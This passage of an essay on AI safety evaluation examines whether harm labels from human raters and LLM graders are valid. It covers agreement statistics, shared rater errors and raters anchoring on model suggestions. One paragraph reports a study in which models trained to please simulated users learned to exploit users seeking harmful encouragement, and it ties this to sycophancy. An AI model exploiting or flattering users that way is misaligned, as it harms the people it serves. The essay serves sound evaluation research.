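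The experts need to agree reasonably well with one another before anyone uses their estimates as a standard. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses for Jafari and colleagues agreed less than expected by chance on one factor (an alpha of −0.203). Asking experts to estimate a number of hospital visits may work better than asking them how harmful an answer is, because they don't have to decide how much weight to give autonomy or kindness.

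A test of prediction also applies only to the use that researchers tested. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do harmful things. Scores on most of the seven safety benchmarks they checked didn't predict how far each model would learn to exploit those users. Models that did better on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's opinion, were much less exploitative when users asked a general chatbot for advice (a correlation of −0.87), but the same test had no significant relationship with exploitation when the chatbot played a therapist (+0.31). Eleven models are too few for precise correlations, but these results are a good reason not to assume that a score validated in one setting predicts harm in another.

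### Comparing people with automated graders

Convergent validity means that labels match other trusted measures of the same thing, but there are few trusted measures of harm. Harvey and colleagues found that poor documentation makes it nearly impossible to compare data sets. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks grouped under the same concept often ranked models quite differently. When two benchmarks rank models differently, one may be invalid, or both may be sound measures of different things that share a name.

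Researchers today most often compare human labels with those of an automated grader. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which is about users with symptoms of psychosis, follows the usual steps. The researchers wrote criteria with clinicians, had people label responses, checked that the labelers agreed, combined their labels into a consensus set, and tested graders against it. They left using domain experts as raters to future work.

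Comparing a grader's labels with human labels is a weak convergent test, because nobody has independently validated the human labels, and the people and the grader usually work from the same rubric. A match shows that the grader applies the rubric much as people do.

One of the better examples is a set of conversations for testing how chatbots respond to suicide risk. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among practising clinicians, at least 0.77 between clinicians and graders, and 0.78 between graders. According to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), when the grader disagreed with the clinicians, it most often rated a response as having high potential for harm when they considered it best practice. Errors in that direction are safer for a screening tool, but they could make a good chatbot look bad. *VERA-MH* says that narrowing the questions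 helped produce these agreement figures, so it is worth checking whether the narrower questions still cover what clinicians worry about.

A less convincing example is Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, who tested the safety of chatbots acting as counsellors. Two experts independently judged whether 100 dialogues were harmful. The researchers dropped any dialogue that an expert marked neutral, which left 91 for one expert and 90 for the other. The grader matched the first expert on 86.8% of dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33. It matched the second on 80.0%, with a kappa of 0.39. The published figures allow us to reconstruct the counts for the first expert:

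| | Expert: harmful | Expert: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: harmful | 75 | 5 |
| Grader: not harmful | 7 | 4 |

The expert considered 82 of the 91 dialogues harmful. A grader that called every dialogue harmful would have matched this expert on 90.1% of them, more than the real grader did. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports the same problem in a benchmark for the safety of AI agents, where always answering "unsafe" beat five of the models tested.

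The two experts in *MHSafeEval* judged few dialogues harmless, and the grader called most of those harmful (5 of the first expert's 9 and 14 of the second's 23). Lee and colleagues describe the agreement as strong in their main text and as fair in the appendix. "Fair" is more accurate, but nine harmless dialogues are too few to establish much either way. They also dropped the neutral verdicts, which removed the borderline cases where a grader is most likely to be wrong. The counts imply that the experts disagreed with each other on at least 16 of the 86 dialogues both judged, so their verdicts are not a firm standard.

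### When graders disagree with one another

Lee and colleagues also had a second model, from a different company, judge the counsellors' replies again. The two graders agreed on about 53% of the harm verdicts overall, and on 41% to 62% depending on which chatbot had played the counsellor. They attribute the remaining disagreement to real differences in how the counsellors behaved. Those differences could explain why agreement was higher for some chatbots than for others, but not why two graders disagreed about the same reply. Unless the rubric allows both answers, at least one grader must often have misapplied it.

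Much depends on what graders have to judge. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six models the same prompt and asked them six yes-or-no questions about each response. One set of responses gave advice or decisions in regulated areas such as finance. The other answered requests about violence and similarly obvious dangers. These are some of the results for English:

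| Question | Regulated advice: alpha (agreement) | Violence and similar: alpha (agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (almost 100%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

Alpha can be low at high agreement when nearly every answer is the same, but that explains only part of the result here. The six also had different ideas of what "safe" means for financial advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the others mostly called it safe. A developer who validated a grader on violent requests, where the answers are easier, would have little reason to trust it on loans or visas.

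Even a single grader can apply different safety standards to the same response. In one reported case, Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled a response with no warning safe in English, but labeled the Hindi translation unsafe because it had no warning.

### Errors that people and graders share

Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are dangerous, and human raters miss 40 of them because the wording is friendly. A grader trained on the raters' labels learns to miss the same 40. It matches the raters on every response, so its kappa with them is 1.

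Suppose another developer builds a grader that flags all 100 harmful responses and nothing else. It matches the raters on only 96% of responses, and its kappa is 0.73. Anyone who chose between the two graders by their agreement with the raters would pick the one that misses 40% of the harmful responses.

More elaborate comparisons have the same limit. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaces one person in a group of raters with a model, recalculates alpha, and tests whether the change is small enough to ignore. The model passed on film ratings but not on judgments of whether political statements were true. The test is a sensible way to find out whether a model can stand in for a rater, but a model that judged medicine by tone would match the three raters in the children's medicine example and pass.

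Adding graders doesn't remove a shared error either. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four graders with two clinicians on 50 answers. GPT-5.5 alone passed 17 answers that the stricter clinician had rejected. Requiring approval from at least two of the four graders only reduced that number to 16, presumably because the graders tended to be lenient about the same answers. Requiring all four to approve cut it roughly in half. The researchers could discover this only because the clinicians had judged the answers themselves. Fifty answers are too few to decide which voting rule is best.

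As with adjudication, a developer can find shared errors only by checking some of the items on which everyone agrees. In the example with 40 missed dangers, the raters and the first grader both call 940 responses safe. If an expert checks 100 of those at random, the chance that the sample contains none of the 40 is about 1%.

### Showing raters the model's label first

Some teams save effort by having people review a model's labels instead of labeling items from scratch. If the team then uses the reviewed labels to test that model, the comparison is no longer independent. Suppose a person working alone would match the model on 70% of items. If, as a reviewer, they accept the model's label on half of the items where they would have disagreed, they match it on 85%, although the model hasn't improved.

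*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment in which 410 online workers labeled passages from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy or housing costs. Some worked alone. Others saw labels suggested by a model, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen. Five workers judged each passage, and a label needed three votes to count.

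Workers who were shown suggestions adopted many of them, which changed how often each label was used. When the researchers used the assisted workers' majority votes as the answer key, the model's score rose significantly. The assisted workers showed none of the usual signs of careless work. They were no faster than the others, felt more confident, and failed simple comprehension questions about as often, so attention checks would not have alerted a developer to the change.

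Expertise doesn't seem to stop annotators from being swayed by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), average agreement between expert annotators' labels and a model's was 43.9% when the experts worked alone and 71.5% when they saw the model's suggestions. Seeing the suggestions removed about half of the disagreement between the experts and the model.

Suggestions can improve labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who received suggestions agreed more with one another and were more accurate, and they corrected many of the wrong suggestions. A team that only wants a good training set may therefore be right to use suggestions, but it can't use the same labels to find out how good the model is.

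None of these three studies was about harm, but there is no obvious reason why harm labels would avoid the same problem, particularly for borderline responses where either answer seems plausible. Milder versions of the problem are easy to miss. *WildGuard* had a person recheck the items where GPT-4 differed from the human vote, and any label that changed moved towards GPT-4's. The remedy is to have people label a random sample before they or anyone reviewing their work sees a model's answer.

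### The case for starting with agreement

Validation can be expensive. Seven of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that money or time kept them from regularly using experts. Measuring agreement requires neither experts nor an answer key, so it is reasonable to do it first. If raters can't apply a written rule consistently, the developer should fix the instructions before paying a pharmacist to examine the results.

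In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, a paper on educational data, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) recommend using agreement to find out where and why raters disagree, instead of treating a kappa of 0.8 as a pass mark. They add that labels with low overall agreement can still be useful, because if raters from different backgrounds agree on a few difficult items, those items may be unusually clear training examples.

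But some tests of validity take little work, so cost is a weak reason to stop at measuring agreement. If a pharmacist takes three minutes per answer, checking 100 answers that every rater called safe takes five hours. The experiment with polite and curt versions needs 600 judgments if three raters see each version. At a minute each, that is ten hours of work, plus the time to prepare the answers. Eight of the ten interviewees already checked whether a sample of labels seemed right, but they didn't record or publish what they found.

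Agreement alone is enough for some decisions if the raters worked independently. A developer can use it to choose which instructions to rewrite, to decide how many raters each item needs, or to judge whether new raters can take over from the old ones. With enough examples of each label, the developer can also use it to check whether a grader can apply the same policy in the raters' place. In a study by Eshuijs and colleagues, a grader agreed with three human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (an alpha of 0.786 compared with 0.807), but it scored advice as less harmful than they did. The researchers therefore used it to track changes during training and warned readers not to treat its scores as a measure of how safe the responses were.

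Agreement alone is not enough to call a model safe, to set the severity at which to block an answer, or to estimate how many users a model would hurt. It isn't always enough to compare two models either. Suppose both give a dangerous dose in 10% of their answers about children's medicine. One is curt in 20% of its answers, and the other is always polite. Raters who judge by tone would agree perfectly that the curt model is harmful 20% of the time and the polite one never is, and a developer who trusted them would release the polite one as the safer model.
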